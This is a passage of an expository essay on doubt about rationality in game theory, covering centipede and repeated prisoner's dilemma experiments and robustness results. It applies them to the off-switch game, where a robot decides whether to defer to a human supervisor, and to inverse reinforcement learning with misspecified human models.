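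1. Remove plans that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Bob loses the plan to pass at both his decisions, because passing once and then taking is at least as good.
2. Repeatedly remove strictly dominated plans. Ann loses the plan to pass at both her decisions, because an even mixture of taking at once and passing once does better against each of Bob's remaining plans.

No further strategies can be eliminated, so Ann may take at decision 1 or wait until decision 3, and Bob may take at decision 2 or wait until decision 4. The game can therefore end at decision 1, 2 or 3, even though both players are rational and initially certain of each other's rationality. A robot has only probabilistic beliefs about the person it works with, so this weaker result is a better guide than Aumann's theorems to what the robot can infer.

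### What would have happened

The critics also dispute what it means to be rational at a decision that never arises. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, stresses that players have to reason about situations they know will never occur. In such a situation, a player might hold different beliefs than they do now.

The Stanford entry illustrates the disagreement with a game devised by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Ann, then Bob, then Ann again can stop the game or continue. Suppose each player gets 2 if Ann stops at her first decision, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her second, and 3 if nobody stops. The backward induction solution is for both players to continue at every decision.

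Now suppose Ann stops at once because she expects Bob to stop if she continues. Her continuing would surprise him and make him think she was likely to blunder at the last decision. If he thought a blunder more than two-thirds likely, stopping would be his best choice. Ann's choice is also rational, because she gets 2 by stopping and expects only 1 if she continues. On Stalnaker's definition, rationality is common knowledge here, but the outcome differs from the backward-induction outcome.

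Aumann's definition gives a different answer because it judges Bob's plan by what he knows at the start. At that point he knows that Ann would continue at the last decision, so planning to stop is irrational. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) presents a model in which both results are correct, each under a different reading of "if this decision were reached". Binmore later moved in a similar direction, accepting in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

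Dekel and Gul find that in Aumann's theorem and similar ones by Bonanno and Dov Samet, a player's past departures from rational play do not affect what others expect from that player in future. This matches an older idea of the economist Reinhard Selten, who treated such departures as isolated slips that are unlikely to happen again. The idea is reasonable if a player hit the wrong key by accident, but not if the player misunderstood the game. Either way, it is an assumption about irrational behaviour, and game theorists need one to say what rational players do.

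### Equilibrium without reasoning

Players can reach an equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. In his 1950 thesis, John Nash described large populations of players who need not understand the whole game or be good at complex reasoning. They only have to learn from experience which strategies do better. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains how later theorists developed this idea with the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the population's average and less common if it earns less. The same equations describe the average effect of several processes, including imitation of successful players and some kinds of reinforcement learning.

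In the project game, two colleagues can each insist or yield. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population always insist and the rest always yield. When people are paired at random, those who insist earn an average of 0.6 and those who yield earn 1.8. Yielding spreads because it earns more, until a quarter of the population yields and both strategies earn 1.5. These are the proportions in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, although nobody has calculated anything or chosen at random.

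Rational players can also reach equilibrium by learning. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who start a repeated game unsure of one another's types will approach Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs agree about which events have probability zero. This result requires much less initial knowledge than Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions.

But learning and selection do not always lead to an equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards come in three forms, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so their proportions keep cycling. Selection also has no effect on plans for situations that never arise. If every Ann takes at the first decision of the centipede game, every Bob gets 0.10 whatever he would have done next. The share of Bobs who would pass could therefore drift above one seventh, and any Ann who passed would then do better on average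 than the Anns who take.

Robots could learn to defer in this way. If many robots work with rational people and copy whichever robots do best, deferring spreads because it scores 6 on average and acting at once scores 2. The robots don't need a theory of the person, but someone has to measure their success by V. The process also needs many trials, so it can't be used in a first encounter with a new system.

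### Three descriptions of the same supervisor

In the original off-switch game, whether the person counts as rational makes no practical difference, because the robot needs only the probability that the person will approve at each value of V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these probabilities the person's policy. Similarly, at decision 3 of the centipede game, Ann needs only the probability that Bob will pass at decision 4.

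Suppose the person is right 80 per cent of the time, both when the action is worth +10 and when it is worth −10. A modeller can describe this in any of three ways:

- The person is rational but has reversed payoffs with probability 0.2.
- The person follows the logistic rule with a noise level β of about 7.2.
- The robot forecasts the 80 per cent from past decisions and has no theory of how the person chooses.

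Deferring is worth 4 under every description, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot defers. Even a very cautious robot defers if it accepts these probabilities, because it has no uncertainty left about the person's behaviour. The dispute over the axiom of rationality therefore does not affect the robot's decision in this game, though it can in slightly different games.

### When the person's choice depends on the robot

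Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work the case where the person is unsure of the robot's plans. To see why this matters, suppose the person has to decide whether to study the proposal before learning whether the robot will defer. Studying costs 1 and ensures a correct choice, while a person who has not studied chooses at random. Both players receive these payoffs:

| | Person studies | Person does not study |
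|---|---|---|
| **Robot defers** | 5 | 1 |
| **Robot acts at once** | 1 | 2 |

Studying is worthwhile if the person assigns a probability above 0.2 to the robot deferring, and deferring is worthwhile if the robot assigns a probability above 0.2 to the person studying. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the person studies and the robot defers, and in the other, the person doesn't study and the robot doesn't defer.

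The three descriptions now lead to different predictions. If the person uses the correct payoffs 90 per cent of the time and reversed ones otherwise when deciding whether to study, both equilibria remain. Under the logistic rule with β = 10, the person studies 48 per cent of the time even if they expect the robot to act at once, because little is at stake. That is enough to make a rational robot defer, so only the better equilibrium remains, and in it the person studies 60 per cent of the time.

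If the robot's forecast is based on data in which earlier robots always acted alone and only one person in ten studied, the robot will act alone too. People will then still have no reason to study, so the forecast will look accurate even though both sides could do much better. Fixing the person's probability of studying in advance would miss this, because that probability depends on what the person expects the robot to do.

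### When the game continues

When a person supervises the robot repeatedly, the robot also has to judge what one mistake by the person implies about their next decision. Suppose the robot finds out after each decision whether the person was right. The table shows the value of deferring under four models that agree about the first decision. The forecast starts as if the robot had already seen eight correct decisions and two mistakes.

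| Model of the person | First decision | After a correct decision | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs drawn once | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Payoffs drawn again each time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant noise level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast from counts | 4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

After one mistake, a robot that thinks the person's payoffs are fixed stops deferring, while the other three robots keep deferring. Each robot must interpret the mistake, just as Bob must interpret Ann's pass. Selten's isolated slips correspond to the rows where nothing changes. A supervisor who has misunderstood the task is closer to the first row, though few people would be wrong every time.

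The person may also adapt to the robot. If constant requests tire the person until they are right only 55 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 1.5 and the robot would do better to act alone. A modeller who includes the effort of attention in the person's payoffs can predict this decline. One who assumes a constant noise level rules it out, and one who forecasts from counts detects it only after the mistakes have accumulated.

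### When the model must also measure welfare

The descriptions also differ when used to judge how well the person is doing. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time gets an average of 4 from the off-switch game when the robot defers, while one who never errs gets 6. Mistakes therefore reduce the person's payoff, as measured by V, by an average of 2 per decision. The logistic model leaves V unchanged, so it gives this figure directly.

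If the modeller describes the person with reversed payoffs, the measured loss is zero unless the modeller also keeps V as a separate measure of welfare. A forecast of the person's choices contains no measure of welfare, so the robot has to learn V from another source. An organisation deciding whether to train its supervisors could therefore value perfect accuracy at 2 points per decision or at zero, depending on which payoffs it used, even though every model predicted the same behaviour.

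## How much a small doubt about rationality changes the predicted outcome

In the off-switch game, a robot should defer to its supervisor whether it is certain that the supervisor chooses correctly or only 70 per cent sure. In the table with actions U and D, a 2 per cent doubt is enough to change Row's choice. Both examples involve a single decision. In longer games, players can benefit from one another's doubts, and a doubt can change the outcome of nearly every round even if it would be too small to matter in a round played alone.

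### A small chance of tit for tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. If the players repeat the game a known number of times, backward induction predicts that they defect in every round.

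Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, add a small doubt to this game. Column assigns a probability δ to Row being a player who can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever Column did in the round before. Otherwise Row is rational. The argument has four steps:

1. If Row ever departs from tit for tat, everyone knows that Row is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 in every remaining round.
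2. Column can cooperate until Row defects, and defect from then on. This earns 1 per round against tit for tat and costs at most 1 in total against a rational Row. With n rounds left, Column therefore expects at least δn − 1, or slightly less after a round in which Column defected.
3. A rational Row who copies tit for tat never ends up more than 3 points behind Column, so Row's expected payoff also grows with n.
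4. Defecting earns Row at most 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Row therefore keeps to tit for tat as long as more than 8/δ + 2 rounds remain.

The last number is 82 if δ is 10 per cent and 802 if it is 1 per cent, regardless of the length of the game. Column also cooperates until about the same point, if we set aside equilibria that both players could improve on. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1 per cent doubt therefore sustains cooperation for more than 9,000 of them. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

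Even if Row is perfectly rational throughout, it cooperates because it benefits from looking like a tit-for-tat player. Column also benefits from this cooperation and has no reason to test Row early.

Whether a small doubt changes the predicted outcome depends on what the players doubt. A player who adds up the payoffs from each round would never be committed to tit for tat, whatever those payoffs were. If Column suspects only that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, and Row is certain of Column's payoffs, both players still defect in every round. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible, but constant defection remains possible too. A modeller who describes irrational players as rational ones with different payoffs can therefore miss the effect of the doubt, unless those payoffs depend on the history of play.

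Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

### How the doubt grows in the centipede game

In the centipede game with the payoffs given earlier, a player who wants money should pass at any of the first three decisions if the other player's chance of passing next is above one seventh. Decision 4 is the only one where passing is always a mistake for such a player.

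Suppose a known share of players always pass, perhaps because they care about the other player's payoff. The rest are rational and want only money. The table shows how often players pass in equilibrium when they reach each decision, counting both kinds of player.

| Share who always pass | Ann passes at 1 | Bob passes at 2 | Ann passes at 3 | Bob passes at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 14% | 7% |
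| 2% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3% | 100% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 100% | 35% | 14% | 14% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |

When 3 per cent of players always pass, a rational Bob sometimes passes at decision 2 to imitate them. If he did so too often, his pass would be too little evidence that he always passes, and Ann would take at decision 3. In equilibrium he passes just often enough that, after a pass, Ann thinks there is a one in seven chance that he always passes. Counting both kinds of Bob, the chance of a pass at decision 2 is then 21 per cent. This is more than one seventh, so every Ann passes at decision 1.

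The threshold for the change is a share of 1/49, or about 2 per cent. If the game had six decisions and the pots kept doubling, the threshold would be 1/343, or about 0.3 per cent. Each additional pair of decisions divides it by seven. Below the threshold, the effect shrinks smoothly as the share falls. At a share of 0.1 per cent, only 0.7 per cent of Anns pass at the first decision of the four-decision game. A small enough doubt therefore makes little difference in a game of fixed length, but in a long game the doubt has to be extremely small.

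### The centipede experiment

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play for real money. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, described the sessions in *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994). The 138 participants, students at Caltech and Pasadena City College, played through networked computers. Each first mover met each second mover only once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular opponent. One participant left with $75, while taking 40 cents at the start of each of ten games would have earned $7, including a $3 fee for showing up.

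According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took the money immediately, as backward induction predicts, in 7 per cent of games with four decisions, 1 per cent of games with six, and 15 per cent of games with higher payoffs. The lower figure for the longer game fits the calculation above. Only one participant took the money at every opportunity. Nine participants, 6.5 per cent of the total, always passed, and that share is more than enough to make passing worthwhile for a rational first player.

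Players became more likely to take with each decision, and games ended sooner as a session went on. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the data well with a model in which a small share of players are altruists, the rest know this, and everyone occasionally makes a mistake.

*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* reports a second set of experiments, which gave evidence against altruism as the explanation for passing. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Passing did not increase the total, so an altruist had no reason to pass. More than half the games still continued beyond the first decision, although they then ended quickly. Quantal response equilibrium fitted both sets of results.

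Both explanations rely on doubt about the other player, who might be an altruist in one and might make errors in the other. Altruists would pass in the original game but not in the second, whereas error-prone players might pass in either, so the failure of backward induction in the original game is consistent with both explanations. How far play departs from backward induction also depends on the participants and their experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that play moved somewhat faster towards the backward-induction outcome.

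### Choosing the odd type

A tit-for-tat player is one of many odd types that Column might suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that the predicted outcome depends heavily on which type the modeller picks.

Under one schedule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate in three rounds out of every five, and in the other two Row defects while Column cooperates. Row averages 1.4 per round and Column 0.2. Suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance of being an odd type who follows this schedule until someone departs from it, and then always defects. A rational Column who refuses to be exploited gains at most 2 at once and nothing afterwards. Column therefore does better by accepting the schedule until about 1,500 rounds remain, which is most of a long enough game. With the same amount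 of doubt, reversing the schedule lets Column exploit Row instead.

Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this works for any average payoffs that give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does. For two players, a more elaborate odd type can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum their opponent can hold them to. The probability of the odd type can be as small as the modeller likes if the game is long enough. The second proof fails if players always conclude from a surprising move that whoever made it is rational.

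*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also supports almost any outcome, even without doubt about rationality.

A model with a small chance of irrationality therefore explains very little until the modeller justifies the kind of irrationality it assumes. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible the irrational player needed to support it is. Tit for tat does well on this test because it is simple and had won a well-known tournament between computer strategies, while a player who insists on being exploited in two rounds out of five does badly.

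### What a committed player can guarantee

A 1989 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine concerns a patient player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees what happened before. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes a certain action, the patient player can take that action every time and soon make the opponents expect it. This sets a minimum on the patient player's payoff in every equilibrium, whatever other odd types the opponents consider possible.

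Suppose one person plays the off-switch game with 100 robots in turn, in the version where the person can study each proposal. Each robot can see whether the person studied on earlier occasions. At first, the robots assign a 1 per cent chance to the person being someone who always studies. A robot acts alone only if it thinks the chance that the person will study is 20 per cent or less. If the person then studies, the next robot's probability that the person always studies is at least five times higher. It rises from 1 to at least 5 per cent and then to at least 25 per cent, after which the robots defer, so at most two robots act alone. A person who always studies gets 1 from each robot that acts alone and 5 from each of the others, or at least 492 in total. If no robot ever deferred, a person who never studied would get 2 from each, or 200 in total.

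The bound holds whatever other types the robots consider possible. It also changes little with the size of the doubt: even if the chance of the committed type is one in a million, at most eight robots act alone. However, the argument assumes that the robots care only about the current round. A patient robot might act alone for longer to influence the person, so the same reasoning does not settle the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

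### Doubts about what the other player believes

Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is rational. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Column knows this, but Row is not sure that Column does. Row plays tit for tat, hoping that Column is uncertain about Row's rationality, and Column pretends to be uncertain because both players then do better. Adding further layers of knowledge gives the same result, as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge.

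Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that such a remote doubt can matter even in a single round. Two players each choose A or B. A is the right choice in normal conditions, and B is the right choice in special conditions. Each player gets 10 if both choose right and 0 if both choose wrong. If they choose differently, the player who chose B loses 20 and the other gets 0.

Only the first player can see the conditions. If they are special, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms it. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average the computers send 100 messages, and each one that arrives adds a layer of knowledge.

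If the special conditions were common knowledge, both players could safely choose B. But suppose the first player chooses A in normal conditions, as seems sensible. The players then never choose B, however many messages arrive:

- The second player has received nothing. Normal conditions are a much likelier explanation than a lost message, so he chooses A.
- The first player has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost or the reply did, and the first possibility is slightly more likely. The chance that he knows about the special conditions is therefore just under one half. For B to be worthwhile, she would need a chance above two thirds that he will choose B, so she chooses A.
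- The second player has received one message and no answer to his confirmation. His position is like hers, so he also chooses A.

The same step applies after any number of messages. A player who has received a hundred still cannot tell whether the last one they sent arrived, so their choice depends, step by step, on what a player who received none would do.

Whether this matters depends on how much confidence the risky action requires. In the study game, each side needs only a 20 per cent chance that the other will go along for the risk to be worth taking. Suppose special conditions made studying worthwhile and the computers announced them in the same way. A person and a robot who had exchanged even one message could then study and defer, because each would see an almost 50 per cent chance that the other had the information. The problem does not arise in the original off-switch game, because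 the person moves last.

### Common p-belief

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a measure that explains these differences. An event is common p-belief if all players assign it a probability of at least p, all assign a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. Common knowledge roughly corresponds to p = 1.

In the e-mail game, the special conditions become common p-belief, for p just under one half, as soon as the first message arrives. Further messages add layers of knowledge but never raise p. This level of belief is enough to support an action that requires one fifth, but not one that requires two thirds.

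Dekel and Gul report Monderer and Samet's general result that approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, survive if the game is common p-belief with p close to 1. Two people who hear an announcement in a noisy room may meet this condition after one sentence, but two people who exchange a hundred unreliable messages do not.

### The theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz

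Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that the e-mail game is an instance of a general result. For any rationalizable action in any game, a very slight change to the player's beliefs can make that action the only rationalizable one, even if as many of the early layers of those beliefs as one likes stay almost the same. The theorem assumes that for every action there are conceivable payoffs that would make it strictly dominant. Players may consider these payoffs extremely unlikely, or only think that someone else might think that someone considers them possible.

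In the earlier game where Ann picks a row and Bob a column, x and y are both rationalizable for Ann, as are l and c for Bob. Some beliefs match the original ones for ten layers but make x Ann's only reasonable choice, and others do the same for Bob and c. An analyst who has checked only ten layers therefore cannot rule out either action, although an equilibrium theorist might rule out the outcome (x, c), in which each player gets only 1. No theory that makes narrower predictions than rationalizability can be robust to every doubt of this kind.

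The theorem treats two sets of beliefs as close if they agree on the early layers, however much they differ later. The same two sets can be far apart when closeness is measured by common p-belief. The theorem's standard suits an analyst who learns about beliefs by asking people, because nobody can answer questions about the eleventh layer. But if nobody can answer them, the eleventh layer probably does not affect what people do either. In the e-mail game, players who reason two or three steps and otherwise take messages at face value would choose B after a long exchange and do better than fully rational players.

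### When everyone is probably rational

*Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2012) studies doubt about rationality itself. It lets irrational players do anything and limits only how often irrationality occurs. Every player, rational or not, assigns a probability of at least p to the others being rational, and all beliefs come from a common prior. Common p-belief in rationality would not work as the assumption here because it turns into common knowledge. Players know whether they are rational, so a player who assigns any positive probability to everyone being rational must be rational.

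Their result uses correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which a player who learns only their own action always does best by following it. A traffic light works this way for two drivers at a crossing. The possible outcomes are exactly the correlated equilibria when p = 1, as Aumann had shown, and any outcome is possible when p = 0.

The range of possible outcomes varies continuously as p approaches 1. Germano and Zuazo-Garin state that it does so at every value of p, but the U/D table is a counterexample, because the range jumps at Row's threshold of 0.982. If p is 0.99, a rational Row always plays U, so D has a probability of at most 1 per cent, but if p is 0.98, a rational Row may play D every time. In any given game, a small enough doubt about rationality makes little difference, but a doubt of 2 per cent may be too large.

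They also state that if p is close enough to 1, outcomes involving an action that iterated elimination removes have a total probability of at most 1 − p. That bound is correct for each player separately, but for two players together it should be 1 − p², because they can err independently. If each errs 1 per cent of the time, at least one errs in 1.99 per cent of games.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin's reassuring result is consistent with cooperation in the long prisoner's dilemma, because they keep the game fixed and let the doubt shrink, while Kreps and colleagues keep the doubt fixed and make the game longer. A safety argument about thousands of interactions is closer to the setting Kreps and colleagues study.

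A low probability of irrationality is also different from irrationality that reduces a player's payoff only slightly. In one of Germano and Zuazo-Garin's examples, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses only 0.01. A model of players who overlook small losses allows both to cooperate every time. Germano and Zuazo-Garin's model rules this out unless p is zero, because both players would be irrational every time.

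Without the assumption of a common prior, the condition rules out nothing, even at p = 1, because every player can be irrational while being certain that the others are rational. A person and a new kind of AI system have no shared history that would give them a common prior.

Dekel and Gul describe a related test by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, which requires only that the payoffs are very likely to be the ones in the model. The players don't have to be confident that the others are confident of those payoffs. The only standard prediction that passes is a correlated equilibrium that is unique in its game.

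### When players trust some counterparts and not others

These models usually assume that players trust everyone's rationality equally. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, instead draw a graph of who believes whom to be rational. An arrow from one player to another means the first believes that the second is rational and that the second holds the beliefs shown by its own arrows. The model has no probabilities, so a player either relies on another's rationality or allows for anything that player might do.

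In one example, two adults and a child each choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of the others' choices. If rationality is common belief among all three, everyone chooses 1. The table shows the numbers that remain possible in this and three other cases.

| Beliefs | Each adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief in everyone's rationality | 1 | 1 |
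| Child is irrational and the adults trust only each other | 1–5 | 1–10 |
| Child is rational and knows that the adults think otherwise | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Child is rational and wrongly thinks that the adults trust everyone | 1–5 | 1 |

In the second case, each adult knows that the other will not choose more than 7, but that the child might choose 10. Two thirds of the average is then at most 5.7, so neither adult chooses more than 6. Repeating the reasoning with 6 in place of 7 lowers the limit to 5, where the elimination stops. One untrusted player therefore keeps the adults from reaching 1, even though they are rational and fully trust each other.

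The adults make the same choices in the last three cases because the child's actual rationality does not affect them. In general, when one player becomes more rational, the others do not change their choices until they notice. The last case is the riskiest for the child, who reasons correctly from a false belief and chooses a number that may be much too low.

The next table sets out which predictions survive each kind of doubt.

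| Kind of doubt | What survives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone thinks the others are rational with probability close to 1, with a common prior | Correlated equilibria, approximately | Germano and Zuazo-Garin |
| The same, without a common prior | Nothing | Germano and Zuazo-Garin |
| Some players do not trust a particular player to be rational | The rounds of elimination that do not rely on that player | Shi and Naumov |
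| Players in a long finite game may be of any odd type the modeller chooses | Only that each player gets at least what the opponent cannot prevent | Fudenberg and Maskin |
| A patient player facing short-lived opponents may be committed to an action | A minimum payoff for the patient player | Fudenberg and Levine |
| The payoffs are common p-belief, with p close to 1 | Nash equilibria, approximately | Monderer and Samet |
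| The payoffs are very likely to be as described, with no condition on confidence in one another | A correlated equilibrium, if it is the only one | Kajii and Morris |
| Beliefs match the model for many layers but not all | Rationalizability | Weinstein and Yildiz |

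## What behaviour shows about rationality, in people and in AI systems

When the assumption of rationality is in doubt, which predictions still hold depends on how the counterpart departs from rationality. It might err at random, err consistently in one direction or follow an unusual rule. A modeller can't identify the departure from behaviour alone, because any record of choices fits many combinations of preferences and errors. The modeller also needs an assumption about how preferences and errors are related, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred preferences can be wrong too.

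### One approval rate, several explanations

Suppose a supervisor considers the same proposal many times and approves it 73 per cent of the time. At least four descriptions fit.

| Value of the action to the person | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| +10 | Logistic rule with a noise level β of 10 |
| +1 | Logistic rule with a noise level β of 1 |
| −10 | Picks the worse option 73 per cent of the time |
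| 0 | Approves 73 per cent of proposals out of habit |

Under the logistic rule, the approval rate depends only on V divided by β, so watching for longer makes the 73 per cent figure more precise but does not help distinguish between the first two rows.

Confusing those two rows often does no harm. In the off-switch game, multiplying every value and the noise level by ten leaves the robot's best choice unchanged. The size of V matters only when the robot compares it with something measured separately, such as a loss of 3 to somebody else, which an action worth 10 would justify but an action worth 1 would not. The last two rows are more serious, because a robot that carries out the action helps the first person, harms the third and does nothing for the fourth.

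Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

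More data would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Drawing on earlier work, they also conclude that whatever a robot does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

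### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
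- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The true explanation also has to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each circumstance. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

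In the off-switch game, a robot that assumed its supervisor's actions always matched their preferences would defer to any supervisor, however careless. If it instead assumed the supervisor always acted against their own preferences, it would treat every decision as a mistake.

The claim that the true explanation is more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Even without this conjecture, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the true one, in which the person has exactly the opposite preferences. A robot therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help the person or work against them. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

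People do judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" not learned from observation alone. One might be that people do not usually try to fail. A robot that asks its supervisor still needs such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that the answer is honest and well informed.

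### Errors that can fit any data

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payments, so players' preferences are known if they care only about money. This makes inference easier, but a model can still fit any behaviour if the modeller is free to choose the errors. Haile and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in any single simultaneous-move game, even under some strong restrictions on the errors.

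In the table with actions U and D, for example, Column gets 10 from L and 9 from R. Suppose Column plays R 70 per cent of the time. The logistic rule cannot produce this, because it always makes the better option more likely. But Column would behave this way if R looked 2 points better than it is with probability 0.7 and about 4.7 points worse with probability 0.3, even though these errors average zero.

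Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that data cannot contradict the theory unless it is restricted, and propose restricting the choice probabilities directly. An obvious restriction is that players choose better options more often, which rules out the 70 per cent. This restriction seems sensible for random slips, but it also excludes a supervisor whose bias makes bad actions look good.

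Another remedy is to observe several games and require the errors to follow the same distribution in all of them. If L paid 12 instead of 10, the errors in the example would never make R look better, so Column would always play L. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops such a test without assuming a particular error distribution. With two options, the test checks that an option is not chosen less often when its expected advantage grows. A supervisor who approved fewer proposals as their benefits rose would fail it.

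### What a wrong model does to inferred preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. They need a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the standard models are tolerable. They count an error as tolerable if the inferred reward function still ranks policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation, in the same order as the true one.

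A model that assumes perfect choice allows for no mistakes, whereas the logistic model still ranks every policy correctly if only its noise level is wrong. Suppose a robot assumes a noise level β of 1 when it is really 10. It then infers values of +1 and −1 for actions worth +10 and −10. In the off-switch game this does no harm, because deferring and acting at once both look a tenth as valuable as they are. A wrong noise level is harmful when the robot already knows the possible values from another source, because an error in the values no longer offsets the error in the noise level.

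If anything else about the logistic model is wrong, the robot is no longer guaranteed to recover the full ranking. It can still identify the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. A person who makes random slips usually meets this condition, but a supervisor who approves most bad actions does not.

A robot can also infer the wrong rewards if it is wrong about how much people value the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward next year counts for 90 per cent of the same reward now. If the robot assumes 0.91, it values a gain of 910 now and a loss of 1,000 next year at zero in total, so it could add that pair to its estimate of an action's rewards without changing any choice it predicts. For a person whose factor is 0.9, the pair is worth +10, enough to make an action worth −5 look like +5. Larger amounts would produce larger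 errors.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, or the robot is even slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

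Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a huge change in the inferred preferences. With β at 10, a person approves an action worth +0.1 about 50.2 per cent of the time and one worth −0.1 about 49.8 per cent of the time. A robot that misjudges the approval rate by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards. The person would lose very little from this mistake, but their measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it counts the reversal as a complete error.

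### Worst cases and likely cases

These results describe what could go wrong for some combination of person and preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about what usually happens. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred reward function can still be very wrong. But they construct such a person by placing the bias precisely on the actions the robot happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

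They then prove a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of choice probabilities are. The constant c is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to changes in the reward. The guarantee requires that a preferred option stays preferred when its reward rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

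Suppose the logistic model with β at 10 predicts that a supervisor will approve an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time, but the supervisor approves it only 70 per cent of the time. The robot then infers a value of 8.5, so a small error in the model causes a moderate error in the value. The squared error is 2.3. If values lie between −10 and 10 and the supervisor meets the same condition as the model, the guarantee limits the squared error to 2.4.

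Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated people who moved through small grids. These people either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew without sudden jumps as the behaviour departed further from the model. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the robot has to infer the position of the landing pad.

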